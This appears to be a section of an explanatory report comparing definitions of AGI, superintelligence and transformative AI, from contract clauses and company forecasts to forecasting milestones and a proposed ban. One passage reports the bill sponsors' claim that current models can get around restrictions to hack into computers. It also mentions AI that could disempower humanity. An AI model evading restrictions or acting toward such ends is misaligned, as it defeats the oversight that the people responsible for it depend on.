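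OpenAI has since relied less on the term. In *Our principles*, from April 2026, Altman still says the company's mission is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, but he doesn't define AGI. He refers to "each successive level of AI capability" that society has to contend with, rather than to a single threshold. Euronews (2026) also noted this change when comparing the principles with the Charter. Altman foresees times when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further, but he does not repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing.

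### AGI as a term in a contract

For several years, the definition of AGI also had commercial consequences. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the resulting arrangement, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

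The Charter's definition is too vague to decide a question like that, and the companies added a financial test in 2023. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which is based on reporting by The Information, the contract required systems that outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and can also generate about $100 billion in returns for early investors. At the time, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

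A sum of money is easier to check than a comparison with humans, but it measures commercial success rather than capability. A fairly ordinary system could earn $100 billion if enough people paid for it or advertisers liked it, and a brilliant one might earn nothing if a competitor gave away something similar. The wording that Willison quotes also requires only the ability to generate the profits, so the companies could still have argued about whether a system qualified before it had made the money.

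OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, and Microsoft from a late one. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* described a contractual dispute as almost inevitable.

In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) listed what depended on it:

- **Revenue:** OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
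- **Exclusive rights:** Microsoft's exclusive licence, and the exclusive right of its Azure cloud service to offer OpenAI's models to software developers, would last until AGI.
- **Research methods:** Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on AGI. They would run until 2032 and include models developed after it.

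This arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concluded from the quoted phrase that the clause no longer applied, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* also called it an apparent reference to the clause. They are probably right, since the revenue payments and the exclusive licence no longer depend on whether anyone has built AGI.

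### Research automation as a goal

OpenAI's most specific goals now concern a single occupation, AI research. In October 2025, Sam Altman said the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028 (*Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*).

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal, a research intern. It defines this as AI that does clearly specified research work "under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled person several days. The automated researcher, now due by March 2028, is a system that can advance AI research under human supervision and so help produce better versions of itself.

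These goals are much narrower than powerful AI, because a system could meet them and still be very bad at biology or writing fiction. They matter because of the feedback loop that Good described in 1965, in which machines design better machines. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Willison (2026) suggested that it had become OpenAI's "new AGI".

OpenAI supports its claim about the intern largely with figures on how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August 2026, the research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day. A company can spend a lot on agents that achieve little, so the evidence on completed tasks is more informative. Success rates rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.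 That fits the definition, since interns work under direction, but it also means the claim depends a good deal on the phrase "under human direction". People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue and whether to release a system.

The 2028 date is a target as well as a prediction, and OpenAI could choose to miss it. The company writes that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it will slow or stop development if the risk becomes unacceptable. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies the same weekend to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

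### Anthropic's forecast for late 2026

In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) responded to a White House request for advice on AI policy and wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its public announcement of the submission, Anthropic went further, writing that it expected such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and cited Amodei's essay. But Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

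Both the date and the standard have continued to change. On its policy page in 2026, Anthropic is less specific about each:

| Text | Standard of intelligence | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, October 2024 | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Possibly 2026, possibly much later |
| Submission, March 2025 | Matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 |
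| Announcement, March 2025 | Same as the submission | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Amodei's essay, January 2026 | Same as in 2024 | Possibly in one to two years, possibly considerably later |
| Policy page, 2026 | Smarter than Nobel Prize winners in many fields | In the next few years |

The 2025 forecast requires intelligence, interfaces, autonomy and control of physical tools. By early December 2026, AI had met some of these requirements much more clearly than others.

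AI has reached the standard for intelligence in mathematics, where it has proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove. Its level in biology or engineering is harder to judge, because laureates usually win for one or two discoveries in a whole career, and there is no agreed way to compare an AI's work with that. Results in programming are uneven even within one company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents monitored model training well but failed about three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running it. Amodei had argued in January that an uneven profile might not matter in the end, because AI was improving fairly uniformly at everything. He may be right, but the forecast was for a particular date, and the gaps were still large then.

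The interface requirement was the part of the forecast most likely to prove correct. When Anthropic made the forecast, models could already process text, images and sound and operate a browser with a mouse and keyboard. Anthropic had also dropped Amodei's condition that the AI use these interfaces more skilfully than the most capable humans, which would be much harder to establish.

The clearest shortfall is in autonomy. OpenAI's agents completed, on their own, nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, while Anthropic's forecast is for tasks that take days or even weeks. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic allows the AI to ask for feedback, as an employee would, so human intervention isn't always a failure. AI has also done mathematical work that would have taken people far longer than a few weeks. But an employer could not yet expect AI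 to finish most ordinary two-week projects.

The requirement that the AI can control physical tools is weak because the forecast sets no standard of skill. Researchers had connected language models to laboratory robots by 2023, which meets the requirement if it is read literally.

The forecast leaves out speed and the number of copies, although the submission uses the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which makes little sense without them. AI already met the speed requirement in 2024. By Amodei's estimate, it could then read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. Outsiders can't easily find out how many copies of its best model a company could run.

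Powerful AI as Anthropic described it in 2025 has therefore not arrived, mainly because AI is still unreliable on long projects in most fields. The announcement's forecast hasn't failed yet, since early 2027 is still to come. The submission's version is almost impossible to refute, because it says only that powerful AI "could" arrive "as soon as" a certain date, which allows for it to arrive long afterward.

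### Elastic definitions

Critics suspect that companies benefit from vague goals, because a company can then claim success when it wants publicity or investment and deny it when success would bring obligations. OpenAI had a direct financial interest in claiming success until April 2026, because verified AGI would have ended its payments to Microsoft. In *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, Field (2025) wrote that the October agreement put the company under an entirely new level of pressure to achieve AGI while people still disagreed about what AGI was.

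Specific goals don't remove the problem if the company also judges the result. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and publishing the grade. Anthropic also had something to gain from its forecast. The submission asked the government for stricter controls on chip exports and for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and both requests sound more urgent if powerful AI is less than two years away. But a company that sincerely expected powerful AI that soon would ask for much the same things, so the requests don't show that Anthropic was insincere.

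In Anthropic's defence, it stated the properties of powerful AI and a date, which other people can check. They can see, for example, that long projects are the main gap, or that "most disciplines" later became "many fields". They can't do this with the AGI in Altman's 2026 principles, because it is undefined. Amodei's definition is testable even if, as Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* objects, it will sound like science fiction to nearly everyone despite his wish to avoid that.

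Some properties in Amodei's definition are much easier to test than others. Speed and task length can be measured, but testing whether an AI is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" would require a set of problems, laureates willing to attempt them and a rule for scoring the answers. Amodei specifies none of these, which leaves companies more room to decide for themselves on this property, the most important in the definition, than on any other. The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in October 2025 would have given a decision of this kind to outsiders, but the companies dropped the arrangement before OpenAI had declared AGI.

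## Replacing researchers, matching top experts and superintelligence

OpenAI's automated researcher would take over a single occupation, and forecasters have tried to define exactly what that would involve and what might come after it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", uses the term AGI only loosely. In its place it has a series of increasingly demanding milestones, each with a test:

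| Milestone | Standard | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replaces the whole coding staff of a leading AI company | With the AI and no human coders, coding goes as fast as with human coders and no AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Replaces the company's researchers too | Passes the AC test, and chooses experiments as well as a staff made up of people as good as the best researcher |
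| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Can fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Can do the same, with a lead over the best human twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

In each test, the AI hypothetically arrives in the world of late 2025, when the group published the model. Without a fixed date, the standard would keep rising because the company and economy that the AI joins would keep changing.

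### Which would a company rather lose?

The tests for AC and SAR compare two hypothetical versions of a company, one with its human staff and no AI, and the other with the AI and no human staff. The AI is an AC if the second version completes its coding at least as fast as the first.

The AC may use only 5 percent of the company's computing power. Without such a limit, an AI could qualify by using every chip the company owned, leaving none for the experiments the code was written for.

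A SAR also needs "research taste", or skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Two teams with equally good programmers and the same number of chips can progress at very different speeds if one keeps running uninformative experiments. The AI Futures Project allows a SAR 1 percent of the company's computing power for this work. That is less than the allowance for coding, because companies currently use less human labour to choose experiments than to write code.

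The group's earlier milestone had a much stricter definition. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, defined a "superhuman coder" as AI that a company could run as 30 times as many agents as it had research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. For a company with 200 engineers, that means 6,000 agents doing the work of 180,000 copies of its best engineer, whereas an AC only has to replace the 200. But Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the speed and cost requirements would add only about four months to the forecast, because AI was already faster and cheaper than people at the tasks it could do.

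### Progress without people

A company that would rather lose its people than its AI might still suffer badly without them. Cotra's definition addresses this by measuring how much output falls when the humans leave. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25 percent. Cotra calls the number arbitrary and uses the terms adequacy, parity and supremacy for the stages on either side of this threshold.

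If nobody did any farm work, farm output would fall by 100 percent, because the tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle. If farmers gave up their machines instead, yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent. The two losses add up to far more than 100 percent because people and machines make each other more productive, so a large contribution from machines doesn't show that they can do the work alone.

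The same is true of AI research. In the following invented example, a company's people and AI together always produce 100 units of research:

| Stage | People alone | AI alone | Loss without people | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 60 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| Adequacy | 30 | 5 | 95% | 70% |
| Parity | 20 | 30 | 70% | 80% |
| Cotra's full automation | 5 | 80 | 20% | 95% |
| Supremacy | 2 | 110 | 10% gain | 98% |

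The figures for people alone fall even though people don't get worse at research, because each row rescales total output to 100 and their share shrinks as the total grows.

At parity the AI alone produces more than the people alone, so it would pass a test like the one for AC. But the company would lose 70 percent of its research if it dismissed everyone. A SAR has to match a staff of top researchers, which is harder. If such a staff could produce 40 units in the parity row, a SAR would also have to produce 40, and the company would still lose 60 percent of its research by dismissing the people. The AI Futures Project describes a SAR as making all human researchers "obsolete", but its test doesn't require that. People are obsolete only at supremacy, when they hinder the AI. Chess has reached this stage, since a person paired with a chess program can draw against another program only by deferring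 to their own program on every move.

Cotra expected the 25 percent threshold to come somewhat after parity. That order is likely but not certain. If a shortage of chips limited research more than a shortage of labour did, a company might lose 20 percent of its progress without its people and only 10 percent without its AI. It would then meet the threshold before parity, because its people would still matter more than its AI.

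Adequacy is the hardest of these stages to observe. An AI that could barely keep research going would do it so badly that no company would hand the work over to it, so the milestone could pass without anyone noticing.

### Why a fivefold speed-up is not fivefold progress

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposes a measure that applies while people are still working, since a company is unlikely to remove all its researchers just to test its AI. AI speeds up research labour Y times if it is as useful to an AI company as having employees who work Y times faster. The baseline is employees using the AI systems that were publicly available in January 2023. The company may spend as much on running the AI as it pays in salaries, and has about six months to adapt to it.

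Greenblatt guessed that an AI with a threefold speed-up would seem about as clever as a weak junior engineer at Google, though much faster and far more knowledgeable, and that one with a tenfold speed-up would seem about as clever as the median engineer at a top AI company. He put the two at four hours and two days on Ngo's scale of task lengths, with three question marks after each. He prefers to measure labour because he doesn't know how anyone would measure Ngo's levels, even in principle.

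If AI speeds up labour fivefold, progress in AI doesn't become five times as fast. Engineers who write the code for an experiment in one day instead of five still have to wait just as long for the chips to run it. Better software is also only one source of progress. Greenblatt attributes about two fifths of AI progress to software and three fifths to more computing power, which faster programmers do not supply. His calculation for a threefold speed-up, written out for any Y, is

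total progress = 3/5 + 2/5 × [1 + (Y − 1)(1 − c)]

where c is the share of the extra speed that the company loses because its researchers are waiting for computing power. If Y is 5 and c is 25 percent, total progress is 2.2 times as fast as before. With no waiting it is 2.6 times as fast, and if waiting uses up half the gain it is 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt's own estimates are 1.6 for a threefold speed-up and 3.2 for a tenfold one. The second assumes a larger c, since computing power becomes a tighter limit as labour gets faster.

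He suggests another rule of thumb, taking the square root of the labour speed-up. Under this rule, fivefold labour makes software progress 2.2 times as fast, and total progress only 1.5 times as fast. So even if people agree on an AI's effect on labour, it could speed up AI progress by anything from 1.5 to 2.6 times, depending on how scarce chips are. This is a good reason to keep the two measures separate. Two companies with the same AI but different numbers of chips would progress at different speeds.

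*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents a more general model, in which AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. In the most extreme case, each task has to wait for the one before. If AI then did 80 percent of the work instantly, research would be only five times as fast, because the other 20 percent would take as long as before. OpenAI similarly wrote in September 2026 that its overall research progress probably wouldn't keep up with its figures for code written and experiments run.

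A reader of Greenblatt's post pointed out a problem with the definition. Companies train reasoning models partly on data that other AIs have produced or graded. Employees who worked twice as fast but had no such AIs might be unable to build these models, in which case some fairly ordinary models had already more than doubled research labour. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do or typically do, and admitted that this made the definition less precise. The reader then described the opposite case, an AI that is mediocre at the staff's usual tasks but so good at mass-producing training exercises for other AIs that it sets off an intelligence explosion. This AI would score below two on the measure. The reader thought this case unlikely in the short term, but it is still a weakness in the definition, because AI may change research most by doing work that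 no employee ever did.

### OpenAI's agents and the SAR test

OpenAI's figures from November 2026 allow a rough check on how close its agents are to a SAR. In October, the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the software that runs a finished model for its users.

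The 25 percent figure alone makes it very unlikely that these agents amount to an AC, let alone a SAR. Writing the code that serves models is part of the coding staff's job, and a company that had dismissed its programmers couldn't leave three quarters of that work undone.

The AC test concerns total output, though, so agents with a low success rate could in principle pass by retrying. If each attempt at a task had an independent 46 percent chance of success, at least one of five attempts would work 95 percent of the time. But the agents would have to recognise which attempt had worked, and their failures are probably not independent. An agent that doesn't understand a piece of software will tend to fail every time at a task that requires it. Without retries or corrections, a project of ten consecutive tasks, each with a 46 percent chance of success, would succeed about once in 2,400 attempts.

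These figures also provide little evidence about research taste, since the agents were given their tasks, and a SAR would have to decide which tasks were worth doing. Heavy use of agents doesn't settle the matter either, because researchers are still directing them and the test is how they perform without direction. According to Udinmwen, some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, which suggests that they find the agents very useful under their direction.

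It is harder to tell whether AI has reached adequacy, which only requires it to make progress without people, even slowly. In 2026 Cotra thought, but was not sure, that AI agents replacing all the humans would "likely get catastrophically stuck" and that research would stop within weeks. OpenAI's figures are compatible with that view but don't prove it, because success on separate tasks of a few hours is poor evidence of what thousands of agents would achieve over several years. Any answer may also go out of date quickly, since OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

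### Matching top experts at virtually everything

The main reason to expect a SAR first is that it could be hopeless at skills that don't matter for research, such as tax law, film editing or reading X-rays. A TED-AI needs these skills too, because it has to be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That means overcoming every weakness that AI has compared with people, including in vision. Greenblatt, who uses almost the same term as TED-AI, later wished that he had listed full automation of AI research as a separate level, and thought it probably came below TED-AI.

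However, SAR doesn't have to come before TED-AI. AI research is a cognitive task, so a TED-AI can presumably do it, but perhaps only with more computing power than a SAR is allowed. A SAR must work within a few percent of one company's computing power. The limit for TED-AI is looser, since the AI may use half of all the AI computing power in the United States to do any tenth of the country's remote jobs. A very capable AI that needed a huge amount of computing power could therefore pass the test for TED-AI and fail the one for SAR.

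The AI Futures Project interprets "virtually all" as 95 percent of remote jobs, which is stricter than 95 percent of tasks. Suppose again that every job consists of 20 tasks, but that the AI's failures are spread randomly across all tasks. An AI that can do 99 percent of tasks could then do all 20 in only 82 percent of jobs. To automate 95 percent of jobs, it would need to do 99.7 percent of tasks. If its failures were all in a few occupations, 95 percent of tasks could be enough, because the AI could fail at every task in 5 percent of jobs and do everything in the others.

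Which jobs are left also matters. An AI could pass the test without being able to do any computer chip designer's job, if chip designers held less than 5 percent of remote jobs. Society would still depend on them, perhaps more than before.

The test is also easier than the standard because it only requires the AI to automate jobs, while the standard requires it to equal top experts. An AI that did every job as well as the typical employee might pass without matching the best person at anything. The forecasting model mainly tracks ability at AI research, and the AI Futures Project calls its translation of that into general ability "very rough".

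Greenblatt's version keeps the experts and adds conditions on speed and price. The AI has to beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, work at least twice as fast and cost no more than five times as much. The experts may use only AI that was available by January 2023. Otherwise an expert could pass on the answers of the AI under test, and the test would compare the AI with itself. Greenblatt originally required the AI to cost half as much as an expert, but then noticed that a superb AI would seem to fail this test. Once AI could do experts' work, their wages would fall and the price of computing power would rise until employers no longer cared whether they used an expert or the AI.

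### A lead twice as large

People often describe superintelligence as "much better" than the best humans, and the AI Futures Project tries to specify how much. Let s be a measure of ability at some task. An AI is superintelligent at the task when

s(ASI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median professional)]

If the median professional scores zero, a superintelligence must score three times as high as the best human. The group uses the same formula for the superintelligent AI researcher, a milestone between SAR and ASI, but compares the AI only with the best and median researchers at the leading company.

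Doubling a lead means little without a scale for measuring it, such as chess ratings. In the usual rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score ten times as many game points. Suppose that the median professional has a rating of 2400 and the best human 2800. The best human then leads by 400 points, and a superintelligent player must lead the best human by twice that, which requires a rating of 3600.

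The same results could also be expressed as odds. Against the median professional, an equal player wins one point for each point lost, and the best human wins ten. The lead is now nine, twice that is 18, and a superintelligence needs odds of 28 to 1. A player with a rating of 2979 has those odds. A third possibility is the percentage of points that a player would win against the median professional:

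| Scale | Median professional | Best human | Needed for superintelligence | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 2400 | 2800 | 3600 | 3600 |
| Odds against the median professional | 1 | 10 | 28 | 2979 |
| Share of points against the median professional | 50% | 91% | 173% | Impossible |

A program rated 3000 would be superintelligent on the odds scale but 600 points short on the rating scale. No program could be superintelligent at chess on the scale of share of points, because no player can win more than 100 percent. The players and their results are the same in every row. A program rated 2979 would take about 74 percent of the points against the best human, and one rated 3600 about 99 percent, so the choice of scale makes a large practical difference.

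The AI Futures Project avoids these alternatives by specifying its own scale, based on how rare an ability is. A tester would find the percentage of people the AI outperforms and convert it into standard deviations above the median, as if ability followed a bell curve. For example, an AI that outperforms 97.7 percent of people is two standard deviations above the median.

This scale works for tasks without ratings, but it sets a higher bar for a large profession than for a small one. If the best human is one in a thousand, they are 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and a superintelligence has to be 9.3 above it. If the best human is one in a million, a superintelligence has to be 14.3 above it. To reduce this problem, the AI Futures Project imagines that everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance exam, had trained for the task, and uses the median of that group as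 the "median professional".

A person 9.3 standard deviations above the median would be about one in 100 billion billion, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. The AI Futures Project suggests imagining an unlimited supply of people from parallel Earths. Nobody can observe these people, so the result depends on a guess about what human brains could achieve in extraordinarily rare cases. If chess ratings followed a bell curve across all these Earths, the bar would be 3600 again. But if no human brain could play above 3000, a program rated 3010 would outperform everyone in the imaginary population, which converts to an infinite number of standard deviations. The program would count as superintelligent even though it was only 210 points better than the best real player.

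Chess is an easy case, because everyone agrees on who won. For legal advice or scientific research, testers would first have to agree on a way to rank the AI against people. They might be able to show that an AI was better than the best lawyer, but the claim that its lead was twice as large would depend mostly on how they measured it.

### Superintelligence in a bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it outperforms humans cognitively in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and bring about the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

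The first part sets a much lower bar than the AI Futures Project does. It requires superiority in "most" domains instead of virtually all, by any margin, and doesn't specify which humans AI must surpass. A prosecutor could argue that existing AI already qualifies if the comparison is with the median adult, and a defendant could argue that none does if it is with the best specialist in each domain. The choice of comparison matters because violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

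Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives a still broader definition of superintelligence. It covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and those that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition would include most of what other authors call AGI. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the legislation, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, Astra would probably meet the summary's definition of superintelligence.

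The main objection to the bill concerns a different clause, which prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, this clause would outlaw AI that companies already have. The first of the six traits listed in the bill is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development", and the sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". They also said that the models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list.

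This objection is a persuasive criticism of the wording, although a press release doesn't determine what a law means. A court would have to decide how much of the process an AI must automate. If "automate" means Cotra's full automation, with a loss of less than 25 percent when the staff leave, there is no sign that any company has such a system. If automating a substantial part is enough, OpenAI's agents are strong candidates, because they complete nearly half of some research tasks alone. "Greatly accelerate" is just as open to interpretation. Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI, and acknowledges that it is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly".

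The sponsors might reply that they want to restrict some existing systems. The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set rules, and its official summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, whatever their abilities. But unlike the ban on precursor traits, the pause is temporary and has a numerical limit that a company can check before training. Reason notes that the ban's criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Lawmakers could make the ban clearer by adopting a number, such as Cotra's 25 percent or a particular value of Greenblatt's Y. They would then have to decide who measures it, since the companies that the law would restrict hold the data.

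The second part of the bill's definition of superintelligence depends on whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity, not on how it compares with people. A system that could plan and cause a devastating pandemic might meet it even if it were worse than most adults at writing a contract. Being able to prove any theorem might not be enough if the system could do little else.

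## Transformative AI: defining by effects instead of abilities

Forecasters and economists often define advanced AI by its effects instead of by comparing it with people. They call AI transformative if it changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that chose its causes partly by asking how many people a development could affect and how deeply. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) took the agricultural and industrial revolutions as the most significant developments in history and defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change at least as great as either.

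This definition depends only on AI's effects, so a forecaster doesn't have to choose between the median adult and the Nobel laureate as the standard of comparison. A narrow system could also qualify. Karnofsky's examples include AI that speeds up one very important area of science but is limited elsewhere, and AI that makes mass surveillance cheap because people no longer have to interpret the data. He wanted to include such systems because their risks could differ from those of a superintelligence, and because his forecast depended on there being many routes to transformative AI. He gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036. The general idea is older. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that in 1965 Herbert Simon was already discussing, in purely economic terms, machines that could replace people in any function of an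 organisation.

Karnofsky thought that his definition left a lot to individual judgment, so he added a more detailed one. Under this second definition, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

1. It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
2. It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
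3. It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as autonomous weapons might be.

The first two conditions concern what AI could do, so they bring back the comparison with people. Karnofsky later went further in this direction in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, where he focuses on AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. This is easier to forecast than a revolution, but it defines AI by its abilities instead of its effects.

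### How large a change counts

Many people take "transformative" to mean a much smaller change than Karnofsky intended. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, attributes this to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something far more modest. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the original industrial revolution changed them much more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the world wars did. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) also describes the term as ambiguous, because some authors use it for changes on the scale of electricity and others for much more drastic ones.

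Economists have replaced the historical comparison with a number. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, require total factor productivity to grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average. (Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.) Jones requires a tenfold acceleration, because growth after the industrial revolution was about 10 to 20 times as fast as before 1700. His threshold can apply to any measure of progress, including progress against a single disease. If it applies to productivity, and the historical rate is the 1.8 percent a year that Jones uses, the definitions compare as follows:

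| Standard | Productivity growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Historical rate | 1.8% | 39 years |
| Jones's "economically meaningful AI" | 2.6% | 27 years |
| Three to five times the historical rate | 5.4% to 9% | 13 to 8 years |
| Ten times the historical rate | 18% | 4 years |

Jones added the second row because a tenfold acceleration is a high bar. With growth of 2.6 percent a year, people would be about 50 times as rich after 150 years, compared with about 15 times at the historical rate. AI that caused this difference would not be transformative by either of the stricter standards.

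Some authors use the term for smaller changes. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an "extreme change" scenario in which GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030. That increase is far larger than most economic studies predict, but smaller than the near doubling of output that four years of 18 percent annual productivity growth would produce.

### An expert nobody may use

Suppose a company builds an AI that matches top experts at every cognitive task, and the government forbids anyone to use it. It would be a TED-AI, but it wouldn't be transformative by Karnofsky's first definition, because it would change nothing. It would be transformative by his second, because it could do most of the world's paid work if the law allowed.

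The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think cases like this reveal a flaw in all definitions based on effects. In their 2025 AI Snake Oil essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, they consider an AI medical researcher. Part of the job is to run experiments on people, and society will not let an AI do that on a large scale by itself, so the AI can't replace the researcher however capable it is. They conclude that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" describes the state of the world, not a property of an AI system, so nobody could test for it in a laboratory. They think people could identify AGI only in retrospect.

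A forecaster could try to fix the definition by asking what effects the AI would have if people were free to use it wherever it was profitable. The forbidden AI would then count as transformative. But someone would have to predict how people would use a technology that nobody has tried, and decide which laws to ignore. The original definition is also a poor guide to safety, because a forbidden AI that has had no effects could quickly become dangerous if thieves copied it.

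### A system that does one thing

Suppose an AI can design cheap fusion reactors but can do nothing else. If cheap power changed the economy as much as coal and steam did, the AI would be transformative by Karnofsky's first definition. It might not meet the second, because a reactor is not itself an AI technology and, if human physicists had to run the experiments, the AI would not have done everything that scientists do.

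It would also be hard to tell how much of the change the AI caused. Engineers would have to build the reactors, investors to pay for them, and factories to find uses for the power. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that the Roman Empire would have had an industrial revolution if steam power had been enough to cause one.

A narrow system would have a harder time transforming medicine. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, is far better than people at an important step in drug design and won its developers a Nobel Prize. Jones argues that this has not made drug design as a whole much faster, because the other steps remain. Even a perfect cure for cancer would leave heart disease, dementia and diabetes, so a system that greatly extended human life would have to succeed against many diseases. Each new drug would also have to go through clinical trials, which take years. A narrow system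 is more likely to be transformative if its one ability supplies something most of the economy uses, such as energy.

### From ability to effect

Karnofsky expected that AGI or superintelligence would probably be transformative too, and many forecasts assume the same. The argument for this needs four premises:

1. AI matches top experts at cognitive work.
2. It is cheap and plentiful.
3. A shortage of cognitive work is what limits growth.
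4. Institutions adopt the AI quickly.

The first premise is difficult to satisfy because much expert knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. In a debate with Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee illustrates this by imagining that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs. An AI that had learned only from the textbooks would be in the same position.

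Cotra replies that companies can train AI on the work itself, and will want to because automating it is profitable. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first reply is convincing for chip factories but less so for the thousands of obscure suppliers they depend on, because automating those would make less money. The second depends on learning on the job, which Cotra named in early 2026 as one of the main weaknesses of AI agents.

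Recent evidence also suggests that the first premise isn't true yet. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI agents have improved rapidly at research tasks with easily checked answers, but that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the best agents wrote from open-ended research. Cotra's replies, though, are about future agents, not current ones.

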